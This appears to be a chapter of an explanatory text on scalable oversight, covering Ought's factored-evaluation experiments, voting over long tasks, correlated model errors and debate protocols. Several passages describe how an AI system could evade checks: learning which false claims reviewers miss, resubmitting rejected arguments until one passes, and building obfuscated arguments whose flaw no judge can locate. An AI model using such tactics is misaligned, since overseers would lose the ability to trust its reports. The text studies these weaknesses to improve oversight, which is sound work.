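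Changing a plan requires someone to notice that it has gone wrong. CrowdCode's software could detect this when there was a clear signal, such as a failed test or a change to a function's inputs. It could not detect a poor choice of data types, or a program that did what the client asked but not what the client needed. Flash teams relied for such judgements on people who stayed with a task for hours, could talk to each other, and could ask for the team to change.

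The people in HCH could change the plan for the work below them but would have no such continuity. Turkomatic's workers were in much the same position, and their plans often went off course. None of these studies gave workers who stayed only briefly both a good overview of a complex task and the power to change its plan, so the studies don't show whether continuity is essential or a good enough overview could replace it.

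Checking finished work may be easier in this respect, because the work stays the same while people check it, but the plan for checking it can still need to change. If the terrorist mystery were a review of an AI system's records, the reviewer who discovered the alias would have to send someone back to every record already marked irrelevant, which a fixed sequence of steps wouldn't allow.

| Task feature | Typical failure | Remedy tried |
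|---|---|---|
| The requester can't fully state what they want | The content is right but the style is wrong, or a brief message makes a good draft worse | Name the main problem in early drafts and highlight text in later ones |
| The evidence is spread across documents | Workers discard a clue because its meaning depends on another document | Show related documents together, which saved the key document but led workers to skip others |
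| The parts have to fit each other | Two workers interpret the same description differently | Fix shared formats in advance, alert workers to changes, and keep code and its test with one person |
| The plan has to change midway | The workflow continues after its goal or assumptions have changed | Hire experts for longer and let them ask for changes to the team |

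## Judging an argument one step at a time

None of the workers on the terrorist mystery knew the answer, so none could point out the clue that the others had thrown away. When people judge an existing argument, whoever made it has read the material and can choose what the judges see. In March 2019, Ought moved from factored generation to experiments on whether judges who had read almost nothing could use what they were shown to tell true claims from false ones.

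### Why Ought changed direction

Factored generation and factored evaluation tasks can look very similar. In an example from Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), a participant in generation lists all the nouns in a sentence, while a participant in evaluation says whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to the same question.

One reason for the switch was the size of the trees. Ought's groups had taken hours to answer reading questions that took one person minutes, and harder questions would have needed far more work. Ought had tried to save time by appointing "oracles", participants with full background information and no time limit. The oracles answered the subquestions that clearly could be decomposed and left the doubtful ones to everyone else. But someone had to decide which subquestions were doubtful. Ought considered giving that job to adversaries, who would win by finding a branch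 where decomposition fails. That arrangement was already close to having people attack and defend a finished answer.

Ought also saw little point in rebuilding abilities that experts or trained models already have. If a model can answer a question directly, the overseer only needs a way to check the answer, and checking is often easier than solving, as with a Sudoku. But unlike a completed Sudoku grid, a claim about a text may not contain everything the checker needs, because it may depend on any part of the text.

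The last reason concerned training. People doing factored generation produce examples for a model to copy. A model that can't copy them exactly will get some things wrong, and the examples don't show which mistakes matter most. Factored evaluation identifies the better of two imperfect answers, so a developer can use that judgment as a reward. According to Ought's 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, this is effectively iterated amplification with a model that learns from rewards instead of by imitation.

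### An honest expert and a malicious one

Ought needed judges who knew less than the experts whose answers they were judging, so it gave the experts a text that the judges weren't allowed to see. In one example, the experts had read a Wikipedia article about Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier out of wood pulp and ice. The judge, who had never heard of the project, had to decide whether it could have worked. In many other rounds, the text was an album review from the music site Pitchfork, with questions such as what the reviewer thought of the album.

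The judge could read at most 650 characters, about a hundred words. Two experts who had read the whole text each offered an answer. One expert was honest, and the other tried to win with a wrong but plausible answer. The judge could ask them up to six questions before choosing. Neither expert could misquote the text or lie about where a quotation appeared in it.

Both experts answered each question, so the judge again had two answers and no easy way to choose between them. A different judge, working under the same limits, decided which answer to that question was honest. That judge could also ask questions, and other judges would decide those. A branch ended when a judge chose an answer without asking anything.

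For example, the first judge might ask for the harshest remark in an album review. The malicious expert quotes the phrase "a tired imitation". The honest expert replies that the reviewer was repeating what other critics had said, and offers a milder complaint about one song. The second judge asks what comes just before the phrase. A third judge sees the preceding sentence, which names the other critics, and can tell that the honest expert is right.

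The malicious experts also had advantages that the honest ones lacked, according to the Alignment Newsletter. These were meant to make up for the fact that Ought's participants might not think of the best possible deceptions.

Ought reported no success rate and said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. The size of the trees was still a problem. One tree had no answer at the top after more than two months, during which 22 people worked on 195 assignments and asked 42 subquestions. A tree can reach 42 subquestions in just two levels, if the first judge asks six questions and each of the next six judges also asks six.

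Ought responded with a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the experts agree to explore a single path and each concedes the rest of the tree to the other. Debate also saves work by exploring only one path.

Ought had also hoped that participants would discover good ways to question the experts, as people often do when they play a game repeatedly. They came up with some interesting tactics, such as splitting each answer into separate claims and requesting evidence for each, or asking the experts what procedure the judge should use. But many depended on the rules of the game or the format of album reviews. Ought concluded that a few people should work on strategies for longer, preferably people who knew some probability and logic. Soylent's researchers had likewise worked out the procedure themselves and left strangers to carry it out.

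Simple mistakes were also a problem, because a malicious expert could win if one judge misread a question. Ought planned to give each subtask to several people and let them vote.

Rohin Shah, who summarised these experiments for the newsletter, thought they were still too exploratory to support big conclusions. He took the shortage of good strategies as a sign that human overseers will need training.

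### Judging a finished argument

In the next experiment, which William Saunders and five colleagues at Ought published in January 2020, the judges had much less to decide. They assessed single steps of a claim tree instead of asking questions. The format was similar to one Saunders had suggested for the earlier game.

For each tree, an expert read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a main claim about it that they considered at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert's opinion counted as the correct answer. The expert built a tree supporting the claim even when it was false, and a second expert then tried to rebut the tree.

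Ought tested three versions of each tree. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 characters of rebuttal. At depth 2, the tree also had subclaims, each with quotations of the same length. A review might run to 5,000 characters, so someone judging quotations saw at most about 8 per cent of it.

Saunders and his colleagues collected 51 trees and analysed the 49 in which at least four people had judged every step. The main claim was true in 24 of these and false in 25. Of the 2,722 judgments, 826 were of bare claims, 344 were at depth 1 and 1,552 were at depth 2, where the trees had 207 steps in total.

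Each judgment was a probability, so Ought needed a way to combine several of them into one verdict. For each step, it sorted the judgments from lowest to highest and took the value at a given percentile. A tree passed only if this value was above a threshold for every step. Ought calls this a "weakest-link" rule because one bad step is enough to reject a tree.

This example applies the rule to the claim that a film has a progressive stance on gender relations, using three subclaims. The subclaims and numbers are invented.

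| Step | Four judgments (%) | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Do the quotes show that the heroine makes the important decisions? | 70, 80, 85, 90 | 77.5 |
| Do they show that the film mocks a man who talks down to her? | 40, 70, 75, 85 | 62.5 |
| Do they show that the reviewer praises the film's view of marriage? | 20, 65, 70, 80 | 53.75 |
| If all three are true, is the main claim true? | 55, 60, 80, 95 | 58.75 |

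With four judgments, the 25th percentile lies three-quarters of the way from the lowest to the second lowest. All four results are above the threshold of 50, so the tree passes and the claim counts as true. But if the person who gave the marriage subclaim 65 had given it 55, that step would have scored 46.25 and the tree would have failed.

The rule also rejects a whole claim when one subclaim is badly supported, even if the argument could do without that subclaim. For example, the film might be progressive even if the reviewer never praised its view of marriage. This strictness suited Ought, which cared more about rejecting false claims than about accepting every true one.

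### What the judges could tell

Without evidence, the judges did no better than chance. Their median estimate was 50 per cent for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they were right about 20 of the 51 claims. The judges' existing beliefs about films therefore can't explain any success at greater depths.

The next table shows the results with evidence. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepts. The first two columns include all 51 trees.

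| | Depth 0 (claim only) | Depth 1 (quotes) | Depth 2 (subclaims and quotes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Percentile used | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold used | 59 | 69 | 23 |

Saunders and his colleagues chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data, so the settings that gave a precision of 0.91 would probably do worse on new trees. For each depth, they looked for the combination that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80 per cent. A precision fitted this way can be misleading, as the depth-0 column shows. Those judges had no evidence, yet precision was perfect because only two claims passed and both happened to be true.

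The numbers are also small. At depth 2, only eleven claims passed, and ten of them were true. Even if nobody had fitted the settings, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for that precision would be about 62 to 98 per cent.

The experiment also showed no clear gain from depth 1 to depth 2. With the deeper trees, judges accepted one more true claim and one fewer false one. Those assessing main claims in these trees also had some advantage, since they could see up to 400 characters of subclaims, although part of that was standard wording. The lack of a clear gain matters because Ought hoped to judge claims about whole collections of books, which would need much deeper trees. If extra levels don't help with a one-page review, there is less reason to expect them to help with a library. But depths 1 and 2 may be too similar for a difference to show.

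The strongest evidence that the method can detect bad arguments comes from the weakest step in each tree. When Ought pooled judgments at the 25th percentile, nine of the 25 trees for false claims had a step that scored below 25 per cent, compared with one of the 24 trees for true claims. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in a hundred, though the cut-off was again chosen after the data were in. The trees for the other 16 false claims had no step that scored below 25 per cent.

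### How much depends on the pooling

The judges disagreed widely about the same steps. Ought suspected that its instructions were unclear and suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. The question may also have contributed to the disagreement, because judging how likely a subclaim is, given two short quotations, is a "fuzzy" task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for tasks that lack clear criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree.

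Judges also tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50 per cent for most steps, including those with false claims, so averaging the judgments would have let more false claims through. Taking a low percentile of the judgments works better because it gives more weight to the few people who noticed a problem.

Ought reported what happened to the depth-2 results under three different settings. The last column applies the same settings to the invented tree.

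| Percentile and threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Verdict on the invented tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 29 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 | False |
| 25th, 50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 | True |
| 50th, 75 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 | False |

At a precision of 0.60, four in ten accepted claims are false. The last setting is barely more accurate than rejecting every claim, which would be right 51 per cent of the time. None of these settings is obviously unreasonable. Someone choosing before seeing any results could easily have picked the median and concluded that the method hardly works. Ought had set a threshold in advance, based on earlier work, but the experiment had changed so much that the comparison was no longer useful.

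The best setting at depth 2 used the 1st percentile of the judgments. An average depth-2 tree received only about 32 judgments, so this was almost the same as using the lowest one, and a single very low number could make the tree fail. If judges gave a sound step such a number just 2 per cent of the time, independently of one another, about 48 per cent of sound trees would fail. Occasional carelessness could therefore explain much of the low recall, even if every judge had enough context to judge well.

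A veto also makes the result depend on how many people judge each step, because each additional judge is another chance for the step to fail. Ought didn't hold the number of judges constant. Adding judges usually makes a group's verdict more reliable, but under this rule it would also lower recall.

### What the errors reveal about lost context

Saunders and his colleagues then read the trees that the judges got wrong at the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50. They counted nine false claims that passed and twelve true claims that failed, although the precision they report for this setting implies that eight false claims passed. They could list several causes for the error in a single tree.

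| Error | Contributing cause | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| False claim accepted | Judges overlooked missing evidence | 8 |
| | A step was too complex | 8 |
| | The evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 |
| | The claim was not necessarily false | 3 |
| | The rebuttals were badly chosen | 2 |
| True claim rejected | The evidence was ambiguous or indirect | 6 |
| | The claim was not clearly true | 5 |
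| | The tree didn't give clear enough evidence | 3 |
| | The claim was ambiguous or badly defined | 3 |
| | A subclaim was too specific | 3 |

The judges may not be at fault for some of these errors. In eight of the 21 trees, the truth of the main claim was in doubt, so the expert's "correct" answer may have been wrong. The experts' mistakes in writing claims, subclaims or quotations also contributed to eight of the twelve rejections of true claims.

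The remaining problems are more interesting for factored cognition because context was lost even though the experts had read everything. A few short quotations could not convey all that an expert knew.

In some trees, a quotation seemed to support a false claim unless one read the rest of the review. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Both suggest teenagers, but the reviewer was using "kids" and "brats" to mean immature adults. Several details in the review make this clear, including that one of the activists is a college graduate.

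Ought describes the pattern with two conditional probabilities. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text of the review, then:

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

Someone who sees only the quotation should think the claim is more likely true than not, but reading the review should convince them that it is almost certainly false.

The second expert had to move the judge from the first probability to the second with 200 characters of quotation. This is hard when the evidence consists of many small hints. A fall from 0.6 to 0.1 takes the odds from 3:2 in favour to 9:1 against, a factor of 13.5. If each hint halves the odds, the judge needs four hints, and two would lower the probability only to about 0.27. Ought found that about 300 characters would have been enough in some cases, but in others the relevant context was spread over the entire review.

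In other trees, the problem was something the review didn't contain. One tree's main claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its four subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban.

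A judge who accepts all four can easily accept the main claim too. But none of them includes the claim that the reviewer was glad about the spread of the *political statement*. The reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could see the gap but couldn't point it out, because no sentence in a review lists what the reviewer doesn't think.

Language models often make this kind of error too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had fourteen models answer 222 medical questions using four clinical guidelines, and told them to support each claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 gave an exact quotation for 98 per cent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 per cent. Most of the rest were partly supported. When the researchers searched the same sections of the guidelines for better quotations, the share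 of fully supported claims rose to 85.1 per cent.

The model that judged these claims was given the question, one claim and its quotations, much as Ought's judges were given a single step. It had to classify the quotations as supporting every point of the claim, only some, or none, or as contradicting it. Ought's judges gave one overall probability, so they weren't prompted to check each point. Asking them to do so might have helped with the film banned in China, though Ought didn't try a different form.

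Better quotations won't always exist, because sometimes the meaning is spread over whole paragraphs. One review described a film about a woman called Ruth by listing her troubles. An old racist makes her work at a nursing home harder, a man in a pickup truck blows smoke into traffic, and a stranger in a bar spoils the plot of her book. The passage as a whole is favourable to the film, but a reader can't tell much about the film's quality from any single sentence. An expert arguing that the reviewer liked the film has nothing short to quote, so a true claim looks unsupported.

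Clinical guidelines differ from film reviews in this respect because they are written to state each recommendation outright. Overseeing an AI system could involve both kinds of evidence. A log entry showing that an agent deleted a file is easy to quote, but a gradual change in how an agent describes its work to users may be visible only to someone who reads a month of messages.

### Remedies that Ought did not test

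Ought proposed a remedy for each of these problems. One was to let the second expert rebut a step with a claim as well as with quotations. In the activists example, that expert could then have written that the characters are adults. Ought also suggested simpler steps, more practice and feedback for judges, training on figurative language, and a second opinion on each main claim before anyone built a tree for it. It suggested deeper trees for evidence spread over several paragraphs.

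Some of these would work against each other. If rebuttals can be claims, judges need a reason to believe them, so each rebuttal needs its own quotations and may need a rebuttal of its own. Simpler steps also mean more steps. Under the weakest-link rule, each extra step is another point where judges could wrongly reject a true claim, so recall could fall even if judges became more accurate on each step.

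Ought tested none of these changes. It ended its factored-evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and then built Elicit, a software tool that first helped forecasters and later helped researchers review scientific papers. In Ought's *AMA*, a 2022 question-and-answer session, staff described the findings as "brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task". When an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether decomposition had failed or they had chosen an unsuitable task.

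The questions that Elicit handles are easier to split up. To find out whether a study was double-blind, it might check whether there was a placebo, then look for paragraphs that mention placebos, and finally check whether a particular paragraph states that there was one. The last step depends much less on tone or on the rest of the paper. Software can also detect missing evidence by checking every paragraph and reporting that none of them answers the question, which a person with only 400 characters to read can't do.

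Later work gives some support for letting experts argue in their own words. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an experiment in which members of a university debating team argued about a story that the judge had not read. Judges did significantly better with two opposing debaters than with a single adviser who was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. But those judges followed a whole debate, so the result doesn't show that people can judge an argument one step at a time.

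### What a recall of 42 per cent would mean for an overseer

If the depth-2 results held up on new claims, the method would accept 42 per cent of true claims and 4 per cent of false ones. Its usefulness would then depend heavily on what share of an AI system's claims were true. The table assumes a thousand claims.

| True claims among the 1,000 | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | True claims rejected |
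|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42 | 36 | 54% | 58 |
| 500 | 208 | 20 | 91% | 292 |
| 900 | 375 | 4 | 99% | 525 |

Ought's trees were split about evenly between true and false, as in the middle row. If a system were mostly truthful, nearly everything that passed would be true, but the overseer would reject more than half of the system's good work. Almost half of what passed from a mostly unreliable system would be false, even if the judges performed just as well.

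The overseer would therefore learn rather little from a rejection. In the middle row, about 38 per cent of the rejected claims are true. This may be acceptable if a human expert simply takes a closer look at rejected claims, and the method would save the expert from checking about a quarter of the claims. The method would be much worse for deciding whether an AI system's warning about a security flaw deserves attention, since it would reject most genuine warnings.

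If the verdicts were used as a training reward, a model would receive more reward for true claims that short quotations can establish than for true claims that depend on a whole document, so it might learn to stop making the second kind. It could also learn which false claims reviewers tend to miss. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval concentrates a model's remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. In Ought's experiment, those would include claims with a gap that no quotation can expose. The experts who wrote Ought's false claims had no such training, so a 4 per cent error rate is probably optimistic for a model that had.

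Repeated attempts would make this worse. If a system could revise and resubmit a rejected argument, and each version had an independent 4 per cent chance of getting a false claim accepted, the claim would have about a 56 per cent chance of passing at least once in twenty attempts. An overseer could allow only one attempt per claim, but most true claims fail the first time, and they would then stay rejected too.

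## Combining answers that may be wrong

Failure becomes more likely when a system can resubmit a false argument, and also when workers must complete many steps. As with Turkomatic's long plans, if a task has s necessary steps and each independently has probability p of going right, the whole task succeeds with probability pˢ.

If workers get each step right 99 per cent of the time, a task with 100 steps succeeds about 37 per cent of the time, and one with 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. For a million steps, the probability of success has more than 4,300 zeros after the decimal point before the first other digit. Better workers alone won't fix this, because even a 50 per cent chance of getting a million steps right would require them to make no more than about seven errors in every ten million steps.

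### What voting buys

Redundancy can help a lot if workers vote on every step. For example, if a step has two candidate answers, one right and one wrong, a requester can keep asking new workers until one answer is k votes ahead.

To find the chance that the right answer wins, compare each possible sequence of votes with its mirror image. With k = 3, the votes might come in as right, wrong, right, right, right, which has probability p⁴(1 − p). In the mirror image, the wrong answer wins by the same route, with probability p(1 − p)⁴. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))³ times as likely as the second. Every other pair has the same ratio, because the winner always finishes exactly three votes ahead. In general, the right answer wins with probability

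1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The table applies this to a million steps with p = 0.99.

| Lead required (k) | Average votes per step | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that all million steps go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each additional vote by which the winning answer must lead divides the error rate by roughly 99, so about one more vote per step raises the chance of success from 36 to 99 per cent. A task 99 times as long would need a lead of only one more vote for the same chance of success.

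Less accurate workers can also do the job, but more votes are needed. If p = 0.6, the requester would need a lead of about 46 votes, which takes around 230 votes per step. When a step has many possible wrong answers, p can even be below one half, as long as no single wrong answer is more popular than the right one.

Voting works best on small pieces of work. If each worker returned a sequence of 1,000 steps, only about one sequence in 23,000 would be entirely right, and the requester would wait a very long time for sequences that matched.

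### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this voting rule on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. In an earlier test, leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed with more.

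Meyerson and colleagues split the task into single moves. Each call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, included the current arrangement of disks, the previous move and a procedure for choosing the next one. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model returned its move and the resulting arrangement. Once an answer was three votes ahead, its move and arrangement went into the prompt for the next step.

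Before counting votes, the software discarded as suspect any answer that was in the wrong format or ran past 750 tokens (words or parts of words). About one in a thousand short answers was wrong, but beyond about 700 tokens the error rate rose to around one in ten. Few answers were that long, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. Discarding suspect answers still mattered because bad answers tended to cluster on the same steps. When the researchers instead kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, they found many more steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

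The system finished the puzzle without error. One step took 18 votes, far more than any other. In the two wrong answers the researchers published for this step, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and so mistook the bottom disk for the top one. Both answers contained the same illegal move but different resulting arrangements. The software therefore counted them as separate answers, which presumably helped the right answer win.

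This is an easy case for decomposition. The researchers supplied both the split and the procedure, so the model never had to plan. Each move depends only on the previous move and the current arrangement, so a worker at step 900,000, unlike the players in Relay, has no more to read than one at step 9. Each step also has exactly one right answer, and the researchers knew the answers, so they could measure the model's accuracy in advance. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a computer program could solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether models could carry out a very long plan, and left planning mostly to later work.

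### Voters who make the same mistake

The voting formula assumes that votes are independent, but voters who share a misconception will often make the same errors. In a small example, *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) ran Google's Gemini three times on questions about videos and took the majority answer. This scored 77.4 per cent, compared with 78.5 for a single ordinary run. The runs tended to misread a scene in the same way, for instance by counting a person twice if they appeared in two shots.

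One way to measure the damage is to ask how many independent voters a group is worth. For n voters whose errors have an average correlation of c, the answer is

n/(1 + (n − 1)c)

As the number of voters n grows, the effective number of independent voters approaches 1/c, where c is the correlation between voters. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones (*Odds Law*, 2026).

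Language models' errors are much more correlated than that. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. The majority was right on 72.0 per cent of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. If the models had erred independently, the majority should have been right about 94 per cent of the time.

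Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 0.02 per cent for independent voters. Kohli tried more complex ways of combining the votes, including giving more weight to the more accurate models, but the reliable methods closed at most 11 per cent of the gap.

Kohli estimates that panels of people answering the same questions are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent voters. This comparison favors people because the "right" answer to each item was whatever most of 100 people had said. A misconception shared by most people would therefore count as correct.

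Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. In Kohli's panel, the three most similar pairs all came from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a real drop in correlation may achieve little. If two checkers accept a false claim with probabilities a and b, and their errors have correlation c, the chance that both accept it is

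ab + c√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Suppose two checkers each accept 20 per cent of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same 4 per cent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, that overlap would be about 10 per cent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce it only to about 8 per cent, whereas halving each checker's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it to about 4 per cent.

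The two correlations in this example come from the researchers' measurements on 15 models. They trained simple classifiers to judge claims from a model's internal activity, then compared pairs from the same model family with pairs from different families. The correlation was 0.36 for same-family pairs and 0.26 for different-family pairs, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. An overseer choosing a second checker should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

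More accurate language models may make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even after accounting for whether they shared a developer. Some of the overlap may come from errors in the answer key, since accurate models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

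The same trade-off appears when the votes are all answers from a single model, as in the Hanoi experiment. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen models with step-by-step reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on a set of maths problems, the chance of a match rose from 30 to 49 per cent. But the models were also wrong less often with reasoning on, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting helped about as much either way.

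### Steps that most voters get wrong

Voting lowers the chance of getting a question right when the most common answer is wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small models answer each of 198 graduate-level science questions at least 64 times. Taking the majority answer lowered the chance of being right on 57 per cent of the questions for one model and 66 per cent for the other. Average accuracy still rose by three or four percentage points, because voting helped a great deal on some of the remaining questions.

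An average like this can hide a step that usually fails, which is a serious problem when every step is necessary, because doing better on other steps can't make up for it. The million-step task above might contain one step on which workers choose the right answer only 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer the rest of the time. With a lead of four, that step would go right about 16 per cent of the time, so the whole task would succeed at most that often. Raising the lead to six would make the other steps more reliable but cut this step's chance to 8 per cent.

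The models in Bahuguna's study were weak, and stronger ones would get fewer of these questions wrong, but there are some questions that no available model answers correctly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, collected answers from 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2 per cent, so no method that picks one of their answers could score above 94.8 per cent. The correlations between pairs of models implied that all would fail on only about 2.3 per cent of the problems, so measuring models two at a time can make a large panel look safer than it is. With only 17 such problems, though, a few faulty answer keys would change the result noticeably.

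Agreement among a model's answers is a poor guide to which steps an overseer can safely settle by majority vote. On the questions where each of Bahuguna's two models gave its most consistent answers, the majority answer was right only 53 per cent of the time for one model and 29 per cent for the other.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that needs no answer key. They ask two models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers, up to 37 per cent were false, and this check alone could show that at least 11 per cent were. But it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. Training a checker to be consistent could therefore hide its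 mistakes without removing them.

### When every piece is right and the split is wrong

Suppose an overseer checks whether a bridge design is safe by asking workers one question about the strength of each beam. The workers could answer every question correctly and still approve a bridge that wind will shake apart, because none of the questions were about wind. Having more workers vote on each answer would make the overseer more confident without revealing the missing question.

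*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported a similar problem in debates between people. A dishonest debater could make several claims that were all correct but together gave a misleading impression. The honest debater had to dispute one of them, but none was wrong. Barnes and Christiano then added a question to each round about whether its claims supported the answer, so that the honest debater could dispute that instead.

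People can vote on such a question too, but its answer may be harder to judge than the pieces are. Turkomatic's voters chose between ways of splitting a task and mostly favoured the longer lists. Meyerson and colleagues had more success in a small multiplication experiment, in which some agents proposed ways to split each problem and others voted on them. With enough votes, the system multiplied five-digit numbers correctly every time and six-digit numbers 95 per cent of the time. But most people learn a reliable way to split multiplication at school, and the models had presumably seen it many times in training, whereas no similar method exists for deciding what could go wrong with a new bridge.

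### A flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano found a harder problem that their new rules didn't solve. In what they call an obfuscated argument, both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, so they know some step is flawed, but neither knows which one.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has managed to factor. A quick test shows that the number is composite but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no smaller factors, by picking some number X and arguing that there are none below X and none above it. One of these subclaims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing where the factors lie, and splitting the range again just produces more subclaims of the same kind.

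Ordinary debate relies on the opponent to find the mistake. In the example of counting primes, Bob could win only because he knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted. Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle very hard problems, but they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. These looked much like honest arguments, so a judge could not easily guard against them by distrusting arguments whose flaws would be hard to find. That approach would work for RSA-2048, where testing whether a number is prime is plainly easier than factoring it.

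A dishonest debater can follow their recipe without knowing where the flaw is. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must also be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. If a wrong answer rests on ten independent subclaims of this kind, the chance that all ten are true is only about one in a thousand. The debater can still sincerely say that each subclaim is plausible.

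The honest debater can reply only that the argument has many steps, each with a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest opponent can say the same about an honest argument. Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest arguments about the physics questions. With less than half of each laid out, they already had around 30 steps, and the largest disagreement over any step was whether it was about 100 per cent or 96 per cent likely to be right. Few judges could tell such probabilities apart. Yet if 30 independent steps each had a 96 per cent chance of being right, all of them would be right only 29 per cent of the time.

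Checking steps at random works only for some arguments. If one step in a thousand is wrong and that ruins the conclusion, checking 100 steps finds it 10 per cent of the time. If the conclusion fails only when at least a tenth of the steps are wrong, checking 29 steps finds a mistake in a bad argument about 95 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors, and they thought many important decisions had no such argument behind them.

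They give worked examples but no count of how often obfuscation succeeded, so their evidence shows that the strategy exists but not how common it would be. They did try the debates on people motivated to look for weaknesses, so the problem is hard to dismiss as purely theoretical.

The debaters could write out every step for a checker to read, but this may be impractical. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an AI system may reach an answer through a short computation whose human-readable version is too long for it to produce.

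### Estimating the risk of a flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument. Alice, the prover, divides her argument into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks one subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim further. She gains if she is right about the direction and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to Bob's error. In every round but the last, the protocol measures that error by comparing Bob's estimate with the probability implied by his estimates one level down. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim.

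Suppose Alice makes four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false, so the argument fails, and that each has a 75 per cent chance of being true. Alice has to bet against one of these estimates. If she bets that it is too low, she gains 0.25 when the subclaim is true, which happens three times out of four, and loses 0.75 when it is false. Because she doesn't know which subclaim is false, she gains nothing on average, and the same is true if she bets that the estimate is too high.

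The same thing could happen in a code review. Bob may not be able to find a bug in a huge, tangled function, but he can say that it probably has bugs. Alice must then supply enough tests that her claim is convincing even if some of them prove little.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average gain very small without needing vastly more computing power than she has. But in their bound, each extra subclaim at a level multiplies Bob's work by about eight, so the method suits arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

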